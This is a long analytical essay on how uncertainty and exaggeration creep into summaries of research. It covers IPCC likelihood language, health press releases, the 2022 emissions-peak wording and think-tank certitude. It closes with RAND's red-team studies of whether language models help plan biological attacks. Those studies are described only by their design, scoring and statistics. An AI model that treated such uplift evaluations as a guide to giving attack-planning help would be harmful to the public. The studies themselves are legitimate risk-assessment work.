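| Fourth (2007) | 87 | 60 | 20 | 7 | 68.9% |
| Fifth (2014) | 195 | 137 | 50 | 8 | 70.2% |

Nearly all of the rise in the last column comes from a drop in the number of weaker statements, from 257 in the first row to 58 in the last. The number of firm statements hardly changed, from 126 to 137, so the column is a poor measure of how far climate science advanced in those two decades.

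Part of that fall may come from changes in the documents. The 1995 text is three summaries, one from each working group, while the later summaries each condense the work of all three groups. The 1995 summaries also used no common scale, so Molina and Abadal had to assign levels to ordinary phrases. They counted "would probably" as medium and "is expected to" as high, and another coder might well have disagreed. By 2007 the report's authors had detailed guidance and mostly chose the labels themselves. Molina and Abadal mention this change as a possible cause, along with the growth of research.

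The coding also treats "very unlikely" in the 2014 summary as very low certainty, though an author who calls a collapse very unlikely is as sure as one who calls its absence very likely. This has little effect on the result, because only five statements in that summary fall in the lowest class. Moving them all to the top would raise the share from about 70% to 73%.

#### Three ways to reach 70%

The same figure would result from firmer science, from a preference for firm findings, or from labels that overstate certainty. In an invented example, a report's chapters might contain 100 findings, 40 of them firm, and its summary might have room for 30.

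- The authors pick 21 firm findings and 9 weaker ones. The summary is 70% firm, and every label in it is accurate.
- The authors pick a representative 12 firm findings and 18 weaker ones, then raise the labels on 9 of the weaker ones. The summary is again 70% firm, and 9 of its labels are wrong.
- Research advances until 70 of the 100 findings are firm. A representative summary with accurate labels now has 21 firm findings out of 30.

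To tell these apart, someone would have to compare the label on each finding in the summary with the label on the passage behind it in the chapter. If the labels match, nobody has inflated them, and comparing the share of firm findings in the summary with the share in the chapters would show how selective the authors were. Repeating this for the next assessment would show whether the chapters had become firmer.

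The work would be slow, and merged findings would be hard to compare because they have no single matching label in the chapter. The researcher would also need the chapter versions from before the approval meeting, since authors may later edit the chapters to match the summary.

Neither Janzwood nor Molina and Abadal followed individual findings in this way. Selection is the best explanation for the special reports, because their authors said in interviews that they do it. Selection and firmer science probably both contributed to the longer rise, in unknown proportions. Neither study offers direct evidence that authors inflate their labels.

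### The case that the IPCC is too cautious

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues make the opposite complaint, calling the tone of the fifth assessment's report on physical science "remarkably conservative". They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", which are both fairly weak. They contrast this with scientists' overwhelming agreement that people are changing the climate.

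They blame the guidance, the complexity of the climate and "seepage", their term for the fear of overclaiming that grows in authors who expect attacks from opponents of climate science. They criticize the chapters as well as the summary. On scales of up to 5 for confidence and 6 for likelihood, the average in every part of the report was between 3.1 and 3.5. These averages don't support the idea that the summary's authors generally increased the stated certainty, though they can hide changes to individual findings.

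The result seems to conflict with Molina and Abadal's finding that 70% of statements from the same assessment cycle were firm. But the two teams read different summaries and classified the word "likely" differently. Molina and Abadal count it as high certainty, while Herrando-Pérez and colleagues put it in the middle of their scale. A summary that often uses "likely" would therefore be rated as more certain under Molina and Abadal's classification.

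The count also omits the IPCC's firmest findings, because its authors may state a fact without a label when the evidence is overwhelming, as when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this practice and want such facts to have their own top label.

Their own example of what drives warming shows how far this can distort a count. The summary states as fact that, in total, the drivers have added energy to the climate system since the Industrial Revolution. It then gives confidence levels for ten contributions, four of them high or very high and six medium or low. Anyone counting labels would find mostly medium or low confidence in a passage whose main point is stated as fact.

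The IPCC can report the same model results as a narrow range labelled "likely" or a wider one labelled "very likely". It usually chooses the narrow range, according to Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, which adds to the number of "likely" labels without any change in what scientists know. A "likely" range therefore doesn't always mean that scientists know little.

The fourth assessment also overstated a risk when it said Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to melt away completely by 2035. The intended date was about three centuries later. On balance, the critics have a good case that the most important conclusions should be marked more clearly. But they haven't shown that the labels are weaker than the evidence warrants, because that would require checking the labels against the evidence rather than counting them.

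### What the words mean to the people who write them

Even IPCC authors differ over what the scales mean. The special report on the ocean and ice states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year since 1979. Some authors would read "very likely" as a judgment of the claim itself, much like "very high confidence". Others would read it as the result of a particular analysis, and would treat how far to trust that analysis as a separate question. Janzwood found the second reading more common among the authors interviewed, but one of them said that in practice "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust.

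Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors in 2018 who were working on the sixth assessment and its special reports. Among physical scientists, 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with the guidance on confidence, compared with 64% of social scientists and 64% of engineers. The gap in use was wider: 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very often, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so their percentages are rough.

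The survey also asked authors to give a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with a confidence level. These are the shares of their ranges that fell inside the official one:

| Combination | Ranges that fit the guidance |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

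Earth scientists did better than social scientists, and people who worked in several disciplines did better than those in one. More strikingly, when the survey paired "likely" with "medium confidence", authors gave wider probability ranges that shifted towards 50%, although the official range for "likely" is the same at every confidence level. This is a sensible way to treat weak evidence, but it means that many of them combine the confidence and likelihood scales, and a reader who looks up "likely" in the table may get a different meaning from the one the author intended.

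Social scientists also struggle to fit much of their work into the IPCC's confidence language at all, because it concerns choices, values and behaviour, as one of them noted in a comment on the survey.

### What the words mean to everyone else

Other readers do worse. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, people gave their best guess at the probability the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. This is how often the whole of a person's range fell within the official one:

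| Term | Official range | Sentences only | With the table to hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The test is strict. Someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% would fail it despite understanding the term fairly well, and about two-thirds of people gave a range for that term that partly overlapped the official one. But 32% of those who saw only the sentences and 27% of those with the table gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely below 90%. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the official one.

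The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" need some caution. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences to get enough examples of these terms. Three of the rewritten sentences had double negatives, such as the claim that it is unlikely that there has *not* been significant warming. Some of the mistakes may therefore come from misreading the grammar. The sentences with "very likely" did not have this problem.

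People's best guesses were consistently closer to 50% than the authors intended. If a heatwave with a 95% chance of happening is described as "very likely", a reader who takes that to mean 70% will think the chance of escaping it is 30%, six times the real figure.

Two further groups saw the numerical range printed beside the word in every sentence. Budescu and colleagues found that this worked better than giving the ranges in a separate table. They tested it again in 2014 in a much larger study, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. People's interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning 27% of the time when they saw only words and 40% of the time when they also saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Fordham University reports that printing the range also brought interpretations in different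 languages closer together.

Printing the numbers beside the terms is easy and helps, but most people in the study still misread the terms. One of the researchers told reporters that people's opinions affect how they interpret what they read. Someone who already doubts that heatwaves are increasing may see "very likely (above 90%)" and conclude that the authors don't mean it.

### A correct word and a wrong belief

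Some words for probability mislead readers even when they have a fair idea of the number. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought that scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one with "a small probability", although both phrases stood for the same chance. According to the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), this happens because a phrase like "there is a small chance" draws attention to the reasons why something might happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to the reasons why it might not.

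The university gives the example of a 20% chance of an extreme rise in sea level, which the IPCC's scale makes "unlikely". Suppose that such a rise would cost a coastal town £500 million, and that a barrier costing £60 million would prevent the damage. At 20%, the expected loss is £100 million, and the barrier is worth building. A councillor who reads "unlikely" and thinks of 5% expects a loss of £25 million and votes against it. (Most people err the other way with such words, but individual readings vary a great deal.)

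Even if the council learned the official scale, it couldn't tell whether the barrier would pay for itself. That requires a chance above 12%, and "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, so the expected loss could be anything from nothing to £165 million. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a numerical range when they have enough information.

Correct statements about each step in a sequence can also mislead readers about the whole sequence. Suppose a summary says that an ice shelf will likely break up, that the glacier behind it will then likely speed up, and that the sea will in that case likely rise faster than planners have assumed. If each step has a 70% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. That barely qualifies as "about as likely as not", but a reader who has just seen "likely" three times will probably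 expect the sea to rise faster by this route.

If the chapter gives the town's risk as 20% and the summary says only "unlikely", the summary fails the first section's test of faithfulness, because reading the chapter would correct the councillor's belief. If the chapter also says only "unlikely", the summary passes because it repeats the chapter's wording, but the councillor still votes against the barrier.

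## Where do exaggerations in news stories begin?

Counting the errors in news stories can't show whether reporters deserve the blame they tend to get. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, examined 130 stories about medical treatments from the health section of Google News and found at least one misleading presentation of the results in 88% of them. But they did not determine whether the journalists had introduced the misleading presentations or copied them from the scientific papers.

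Finding where an exaggeration began requires comparing the news story with the press release and the paper to see where the wording changed. Health news suits this comparison because a story often reports a single study, and a university has often issued a press release about it.

### Paper, press release and story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected the 462 press releases that 20 leading British research universities issued in 2011 about published studies relevant to human health. For each release, they found the original paper and any related stories from the national press, the BBC or Reuters, excluding broadcasts. They found 668 stories in total. Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours.

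They looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the paper:

- **Advice.** Coders graded the strongest advice in each text as absent, implicit, explicit but meant for someone else (such as doctors), or explicit and addressed to the public. A release exaggerated if its grade was higher than the paper's.
- **Causal claims from correlations.** These came from observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them to do it. If wine drinkers have more of some disease, wine may cause it, the disease may lead people to drink, or something else may lie behind both. Coders used a seven-step scale on which "is associated with" ranks below "might increase", and "might increase" below "increases".
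- **Claims about humans from animal work.** This category also covered studies of cells and simulations. A release exaggerated if it presented the result as being about people and the paper did not.

The paper was the standard of comparison, and Sumner and colleagues didn't try to judge whether a stronger claim might have been justified.

| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated, after other releases |
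|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claim about humans from non-human work | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Each percentage for press releases is a share of only some of the 462 in the sample. The team could check for exaggerated causal claims only in the 182 releases about correlations, and for the leap from animals to humans only in the 105 about non-human studies. It measured exaggerated advice only where the paper, the release or a news story gave advice, which left 213 releases. Of those, 85 exaggerated the advice, which is 40% of the 213 but 18% of the full sample. The paper's abstract omits this condition. It gives the sample as 462 and then states that 40% "of the press releases contained exaggerated advice", so someone who read only the abstract would probably think about 185 releases did, more than twice the real number.

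Sumner and colleagues also express the link between release and story as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. For causal claims, 81 in 100 stories were exaggerated after an exaggerated release, so the odds were 81 to 19, or about 4.3. After other releases, 18 in 100 were exaggerated, so the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20, but a story was only 4.5 times as likely to be exaggerated, since 81% is 4.5 times 18%. The two measures differ even more for animal studies, where the odds ratio is 56 and the ratio of the percentages is about 9. The figure of 56 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211.

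Roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated causal claims in news stories were already in the press release, though journalists added some of their own. Applying the rates in the table to the number of stories in each group gives about 75 stories with exaggerated causal claims that followed an exaggerated release, and about 30 that followed one that kept to the paper.

Scientists usually help draft their university's press releases and must approve them. For this reason, Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible for exaggerations, but also blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time.

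### What happened when the team repeated the study

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), several of whom had worked on the original study, repeated it under the same title with "a replication study" added. They sampled 348 press releases that the same 20 universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every text.

The result for causal claims was almost the same. After an exaggerated release, 82% of stories contained exaggeration, against 16% after other releases. For claims about humans, the figures were 72% and 9%. The pattern disappeared for advice, where 49% of stories contained exaggeration after an exaggerated release and 60% after other releases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

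Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add that people shouldn't eat too much of it. The coders had to count that warning as an exaggeration because it wasn't in the paper. Newspapers also have different readers from journals, so advice to doctors may need rewording for patients. The replication's scale had three levels of advice rather than four, which may also have contributed. The finding about causal claims is much better supported. It held up in the second sample and in a reanalysis with a coarser scale, which ignored differences in wording that ordinary readers don't notice.

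The share of press releases that turned animal research into claims about people fell from 36% to 21%. Researchers and press officers had told Bratton and colleagues that they sometimes left out the animals to avoid identifying the laboratories that kept them. In 2014 most of the universities began signing an agreement on openness that committed them to mention animal research in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement probably explains the fall, though a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes. If they are right, much of this exaggeration had little to do with attracting attention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* similarly suggests that most exaggerations are accidents of trying to write something short, clear and striking.

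### Does the release change the story?

Exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news stories tend to go together, but this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose a study finds that people with more friends live longer. A press officer might write that friendship prolongs life, and a reporter who had never seen the release might write the same thing, because the causal reading is tempting to anyone who summarises the study. Sumner and colleagues raise this objection and answer that other research points to press releases as the main source of science news. That makes it likely that exaggerated releases lead to exaggerated stories, but it doesn't measure the effect.

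The way to measure it is to change some releases at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, persuaded nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, to send them health releases just before issue. They assigned 312 releases at random to four groups:

1. For 64, they suggested wording that matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, such as "may" or "linked to" for an observational study and a plain causal statement for an experiment.
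2. For 79, they suggested a sentence on whether a study of this design could show cause and effect.
3. For 80, they suggested both.
4. For 89, the control group, they suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The team then collected 2,257 news stories, and coders graded them without knowing which group each release belonged to.

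The fair test compares the groups as the team assigned them, whatever the press offices did with the suggestions:

| What the stories contained | With the relevant suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% |
| Statement on whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% |

Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and that result is weaker than it looks because it came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence. In the group that received only the suggestion about claims, 49% matched, slightly fewer than the 52% in the control group.

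The effects were small partly because the trial altered so few releases. The first and third groups had 144 releases between them. Thirty made no causal claim, and in another 55 the main claim already matched the evidence. The team suggested a new main claim for the remaining 59, and the press offices accepted 35 of these but only nine new headlines. The control releases were also fairly accurate, perhaps because many press offices had grown more careful before the trial began or because they knew that someone was watching.

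Adams and colleagues therefore did a second analysis, in which they sorted releases by their final wording. The differences were much larger:

| What the stories contained | Release had it | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| Statement on whether the study could show cause | 20% | under 1% |

These results cover more than the releases that the trial changed. The accurate releases in this analysis include those whose writers had been careful without any prompting, some of them in the control group. Random assignment therefore no longer rules out the objection to the earlier studies, that careful press offices may also deal with careful reporters.

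When the releases went out, the main claim matched the evidence in about 91% of those with the suggestion and 82% of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. If an accurate release makes an accurate story 28 points more likely, as the second analysis suggests, the share of accurate stories should differ between the two groups by about 2.5 points (0.09 × 28). The trial found a difference of 2 points. This is consistent with press releases having a large effect on stories, but chance might also produce a 2-point difference if they had no effect.

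The caveats are better evidence that reporters take their wording from the press release. Almost no stories included a caveat when the release had none, though some would have if reporters often took caveats from the paper or thought of them on their own. When the release did include a caveat, about four in five stories still left it out.

Press releases probably affect how strong the claims in health news are, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. These studies cover only health research, so they can't show how often news stories misreport tests of AI models.

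### Does exaggeration win more coverage?

Sumner and colleagues were surprised to find no clear evidence that exaggeration helps press releases get news coverage, though the hope of coverage might lead a press officer to accept some. Among releases with exaggerated advice, 59% got at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for exaggerated causal claims, and 50% and 43% for exaggerated claims about humans. Each of these differences could be due to chance.

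Bratton and colleagues found gaps of 12, 1 and 9 points, none of them significant either. They conclude that there "appears to be no benefit to exaggerating results in terms of media coverage". That conclusion is stronger than their data support, because all six differences across the two studies favour the exaggerated releases, and the replication's confidence interval for advice runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of 36. They also describe an independent Dutch study of 129 releases, in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news (confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). The evidence rules out a very large advantage, but there could well be a modest one.

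It is also unclear how much coverage the same release would have received with different wording. Press officers might exaggerate the duller studies, for instance. Exaggeration could then increase coverage of those studies even if exaggerated releases get no more coverage than others.

The trial varied the wording of press releases and found no sign that accuracy made reporters less likely to cover them. Of the releases assigned to have their claims matched to the evidence, 55% got coverage, the same share as the rest. Coverage was 53% for releases where a caveat was suggested and 56% for the others, which was not a significant difference. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because so few releases changed, but an experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe supports them. In it, trainee journalists judged press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim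 and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which stories they chose. They mostly considered the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

### Drift that begins in the paper

A study that judges news coverage against the published paper can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for "spin" in 70 press releases about randomised trials of treatments and in the papers behind them. They defined spin as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the treatment being tested, intentionally or not. A typical case is a paper that emphasises a promising result in a subgroup of patients when the trial found no clear effect on its main outcome.

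One study of 70 papers and their press releases found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 releases for papers whose abstracts had it, compared with 7 of the other 42. It made no difference whether a press officer had written the release.

Forty-one of the trials also had a news story. Seventeen of their abstracts contained spin, and in 16 of those cases the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news story. Of the 24 trials without spin in the abstract, only three had press releases that introduced it, and the news stories repeated it. In total, 21 of the 41 news stories contained spin, and in about three-quarters of those 21 it had started in the abstract.

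Yavchitz and colleagues also tested what readers would come to believe, the test of faithfulness from the first section. Pairs of assessors read either the full paper or the press release and judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read the papers considered 54% of the treatments beneficial and 26% neutral, while those who read the press releases considered 79% beneficial and 3% neutral. The release gave a different impression from the paper in 22 of the 70 cases, and in 19 of those it made the treatment look better.

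Different pairs of readers judged the two texts, so some of the disagreement may come from the readers rather than the documents. Coders also agreed only moderately on what counted as spin. But ordinary disagreement would probably split more evenly than 19 cases to 3.

Together with the work on university releases, this suggests that many exaggerations begin with the scientists who did the research. If a release repeated spin from a paper's abstract, Sumner and colleagues would have counted it as accurate, so their figures probably understate how far the news departs from the evidence.

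### "At the latest before 2025"

The wording of a risk assessment can also lead to exaggeration. On 4 April 2022 the IPCC published the summary of its report on mitigation, after governments had approved every line. It stated that global emissions "are projected to peak between 2020 and at the latest before 2025" in two sets of modelled pathways. A pathway is a possible future course of emissions that a computer model calculates from a set of assumptions. The first set has a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, with at most a small temporary overshoot. The second has a chance above 67% of limiting it to 2°C, and assumes immediate action.

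The IPCC's press release from the same day, *The evidence is clear* (2022), states more bluntly that, in the scenarios the scientists assessed, limiting warming to around 1.5°C "requires" emissions "to peak before 2025 at the latest". The press office had cut the words "between 2020 and", the only sign in the original sentence that the peak might come at the start of the period.

Reporters then converted the date into the time remaining. The AFP story that CGTN published as *Emissions must peak before 2025 for 'liveable future'* (2022) opened by giving humanity "less than three years" to halt the rise in carbon pollution. Inside Climate News' *One Last Climate Warning in New IPCC Report* said emissions needed to peak "by 2025", which is even looser than "before 2025".

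On 16 April the BBC published McGrath's *Climate change*, which The ASEAN Post carried at greater length as *Climate Change*. According to McGrath, most outlets had taken the finding to mean that emissions could rise until 2025 and the world could still stay under 1.5°C. IPCC authors told the BBC that this was wrong and that emissions had to fall immediately. McGrath gives no count of the outlets, and the AFP story contains no advice to wait. But a deadline three years away implies that there are three years to use. So "less than three years", although it sounds more alarming than the IPCC's sentence, suggests less action than the pathways behind that sentence require.

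#### What the models could and couldn't date

The models calculate emissions only for every fifth year. A simplified pathway might have emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2020, 43 billion in 2025 and 31 billion in 2030. (The first and last figures are close to the IPCC's own, and the middle one is invented.) The 2020 figure is the highest of the three, but the model has no values for 2021 to 2024. Its users can say only that emissions peaked in 2020 or later, but before 2025, when they were already lower.

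The models therefore could not give a more precise date than "before 2025", and nobody had calculated it as the last safe date. Joeri Rogelj, one of the report's lead authors, told the BBC that emissions fall between 2020 and 2025 in any scenario in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Rogelj had already published a guide to misreadings, *How not to interpret the emissions scenarios in the IPCC report* (2022).

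The difference matters even if the world meets the same target for 2030. In the simplified pathway, emissions fall in a straight line and total 430 billion tonnes over the decade. If they stay at 55 billion tonnes a year until 2025 and then fall to 31 billion a year by 2030, the total is 490 billion. The extra 60 billion tonnes is more than a year of global emissions at the 2019 rate.

#### What the summary's authors could and couldn't write

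The journalists had good reason to read the sentence that way. Glen Peters, another lead author, said the text "does give the impression that you've got to 2025" and called the wording unfortunate.

Part of the problem was that the pandemic delayed the report by about a year. Most of the models had emissions peaking in 2020, two years before it came out. Edward Byers, a contributing author, explained that the headline statement could not say emissions should already have peaked, because governments and scientists had to agree on a message that was accurate without prescribing policy. They discussed "now" and "immediately" at length during the approval session, but some participants worried that such words would soon be out of date. Byers thought "immediately" would have been the best choice.

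The correct reading could be found elsewhere in the summary. A footnote to a large table explains the five-year intervals and says that emissions in these pathways peak "as soon as possible". Another headline statement says that the pathways involve "rapid and deep and in most cases immediate" reductions. Jim Skea, the working group's co-chair, also said in the press release that it was "now or never". A careful reader could have combined these statements, but a reporter on a deadline was more likely to use the sentence that included a date.

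#### A condition that went missing

The press office made another change that the BBC story didn't mention. The summary's statement about 2°C covers only pathways that "assume immediate action". The press office left out this condition, which made the finding sound stronger. It wrote that limiting warming to around 2°C "still requires" emissions to peak before 2025, and AFP repeated the claim.

The press release made the finding on 1.5°C too lenient and the one on 2°C too strict. The summary's own table contradicts the release on 2°C. It includes 97 pathways that have a chance above 67% of staying below 2°C even though countries only keep to their existing pledges until 2030. In these pathways, emissions in 2030 are about 5% lower than in 2019, and the range of peak dates extends to 2030. The IPCC warns that they depend on an unprecedented acceleration of cuts after 2030 and are less likely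 to be feasible. A later peak would therefore have been risky, but the models didn't show that it would make staying below 2°C impossible.

The correction, in The ASEAN Post's version, slightly misquotes the summary, giving "at the latest by 2025" instead of "before 2025". The date also remained in use after the correction. Climate Analytics' *When will global greenhouse gas emissions peak?*, written while emissions were on course to rise in 2023, treats a peak before 2025 as a milestone that the world might still meet. Peters later told Drilled that global emissions were still rising, and fossil emissions were projected to increase by 1.1% in 2025.

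#### The "12 years" of 2018

The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C was published in October 2018. In its pathways with little or no overshoot of that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Headline writers and campaigners subtracted 2018 from 2030 and announced that the world had 12 years to prevent catastrophe. Some people took this to mean that action could wait until nearly 2030, and others that nothing done after 2030 would help.

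In the pathways, emissions had to be down by almost half by 2030, so the cuts had to start long before then. Every further fraction of a degree would do more damage whether or not the world met the target, so cuts would still matter after 2030. The sentence about 2030 was clear, unlike the 2022 wording. The exaggeration came from treating 2030, a point along a pathway, as a final deadline.

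## How do think-tank reports, forecasts and surveys change as they are publicised?

A university press office usually publicises a paper that a journal has already reviewed. Think-tank staff tend to write the report, the two-page brief, the press release and often a newspaper opinion article themselves, and in many cases no journal has reviewed any of it. The people who write the short versions should therefore know the caveats better than anyone. But they also want a government to act, and it is easier to argue for action with a single firm number than with a range.

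### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career on this habit. Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, argued that analysts regularly predict the effects of policies with a confidence their evidence can't support. "Incredible" has its literal sense here: the certitude isn't credible. Manski listed six practices:

- Conventional certitude: people generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be.
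- Duelling certitudes: analysts start from different assumptions and make contradictory predictions, each without hedging.
- Conflating science and advocacy: an analyst chooses assumptions because they lead to the desired conclusion.
- Wishful extrapolation: an analyst applies a result to another time or place on assumptions that are hard to defend.
- Illogical certitude: an analyst draws an unfounded conclusion through an error in logic.
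- Media overreach: the public hears about an analysis too early or in an exaggerated form.

Only the last of these starts with journalists.

Suppose a city pays for 1,000 unemployed people to take a training course. A year later, researchers can reach only 600 of them, of whom 360 have jobs. The employment rate for all 1,000 is 36% if none of the other 400 has a job, and 76% if all of them do. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the rate is somewhere in that range.

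An analyst who wants a single figure can assume that the missing people found work at the same rate as the others, which gives 60%. The city then states in its brief that 60% of trainees found work. The assumption may well be wrong, since people without jobs might be more likely to have moved away or stopped answering the phone. An analyst who assumes only that the missing people did no better than the others would report a range of 36% to 60%. If half of such people usually find work without a course, the single figure makes the course look like a success, but both ranges include 50% and so leave open whether it helped.

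Manski recommends that analysts publish the interval, and argues that policymakers can still make reasonable choices with it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this approach to AI, describing how an analyst can start with assumptions strong enough to give a single answer, then weaken them step by step and see how quickly that answer widens into a range. But the scientific community rewards strong and novel findings, which tempts researchers to assume more than they can defend, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

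### How often do think tanks misreport their own findings?

Nobody knows how think-tank reports, forecasts and surveys change as they are publicised. The nearest thing to a systematic check comes from the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, which asks academics to review think-tank reports on schools. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a report's conclusions follow from its own evidence, and have often found that the conclusions don't.

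This evidence is limited. The center chooses which reports to review, it has taken money for the work from a group that teachers' unions support, and its reviewers have often criticised policies that those unions oppose. The reviewers also judge a report's methods and use of other research, so a bad review doesn't always mean that the summary misstated the data. There seems to be no study of think tanks like those that compared hundreds of university press releases with the papers behind them.

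The three AI cases that follow can show how drift happens, but they are no substitute for such a study. All three attracted a lot of attention, so they can't show how common drift is.

### RAND on chatbots and biological attacks

RAND is a large American nonprofit that does policy research, much of it for the government. In October 2023 it published preliminary findings on whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help terrorists plan a biological attack. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that the models could produce worrying text, but left the effect on real attacks to future research.

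The Guardian's headline, "AI chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, report finds", was close to what RAND told its own readers. In the newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND wrote that the models' outputs "could assist in planning a biological attack". But the headline left out RAND's caveat, in the next sentence, that it "remains to be seen" whether this was a new level of threat, given how much harmful information was already online.

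#### What the final study tested

The final report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), addressed the question the first had left open. The researchers wrote four scenarios and assigned three teams to each. Each team of three played attackers and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. One team per scenario had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models. Three extra teams with less relevant expertise also used the models.

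Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is weak on either. Scores of 9 and 1 give √(9 × 1) = 3, where an ordinary average would give 5.

One study found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. DailyAI reported that the plans written with a model scored slightly lower and that no team produced a workable plan.

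A result like this can mean that the models gave no help, or that the study was too small to detect the help they gave. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. Such differences make any effect of the models harder to detect. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that scores varied between teams with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure). With four main teams working without a model and eight with one, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.4 points on the nine-point scale to be statistically significant. If the models improved plans by a full point, the study would probably not detect it.

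#### From "no significant difference" to "do not increase"

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Final report, result | "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans" |
| Final report, conclusion | "LLMs do not substantially increase the risks associated with biological weapon attack planning" |
| RAND's newsletter | "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack" |

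The first row describes the outcome of a test, and the second is a judgment about the world. The third, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), drops the word "substantially". This is Manski's problem again. A non-significant result means that the interval for the effect includes zero, but the newsletter reported the effect as zero. RAND also told its readers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The models described as "today's" were two that the researchers had used as of summer 2023.

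The newsletter did limit its claim to non-state attackers and mention that the technology would keep changing. The overstatement began in the report, whose key findings open with the claim that attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier". The next finding is that the research did not measure how far beyond that frontier it lies.

Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggested that RAND's conclusion might be an overstatement, and made the same criticism of an OpenAI study that found GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The OpenAI study tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a biological threat. Critics also objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant.

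RAND's newsletter kept the main caveat on the alarming finding in October but dropped the one on the reassuring finding in January. Two emails don't establish a pattern, but they show that publicity from an organisation that studies dangers can understate them.

#### RAND's later warnings

Later in 2024, two RAND researchers co-wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, an article in Nature that urged governments to work out faster which risks deserved most attention and how to test for them. On 31 December 2025, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Many experts believe that building a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn by practice and can't get from a text. Brent and McKelvey dispute how much protection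 this gives, partly by looking at a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

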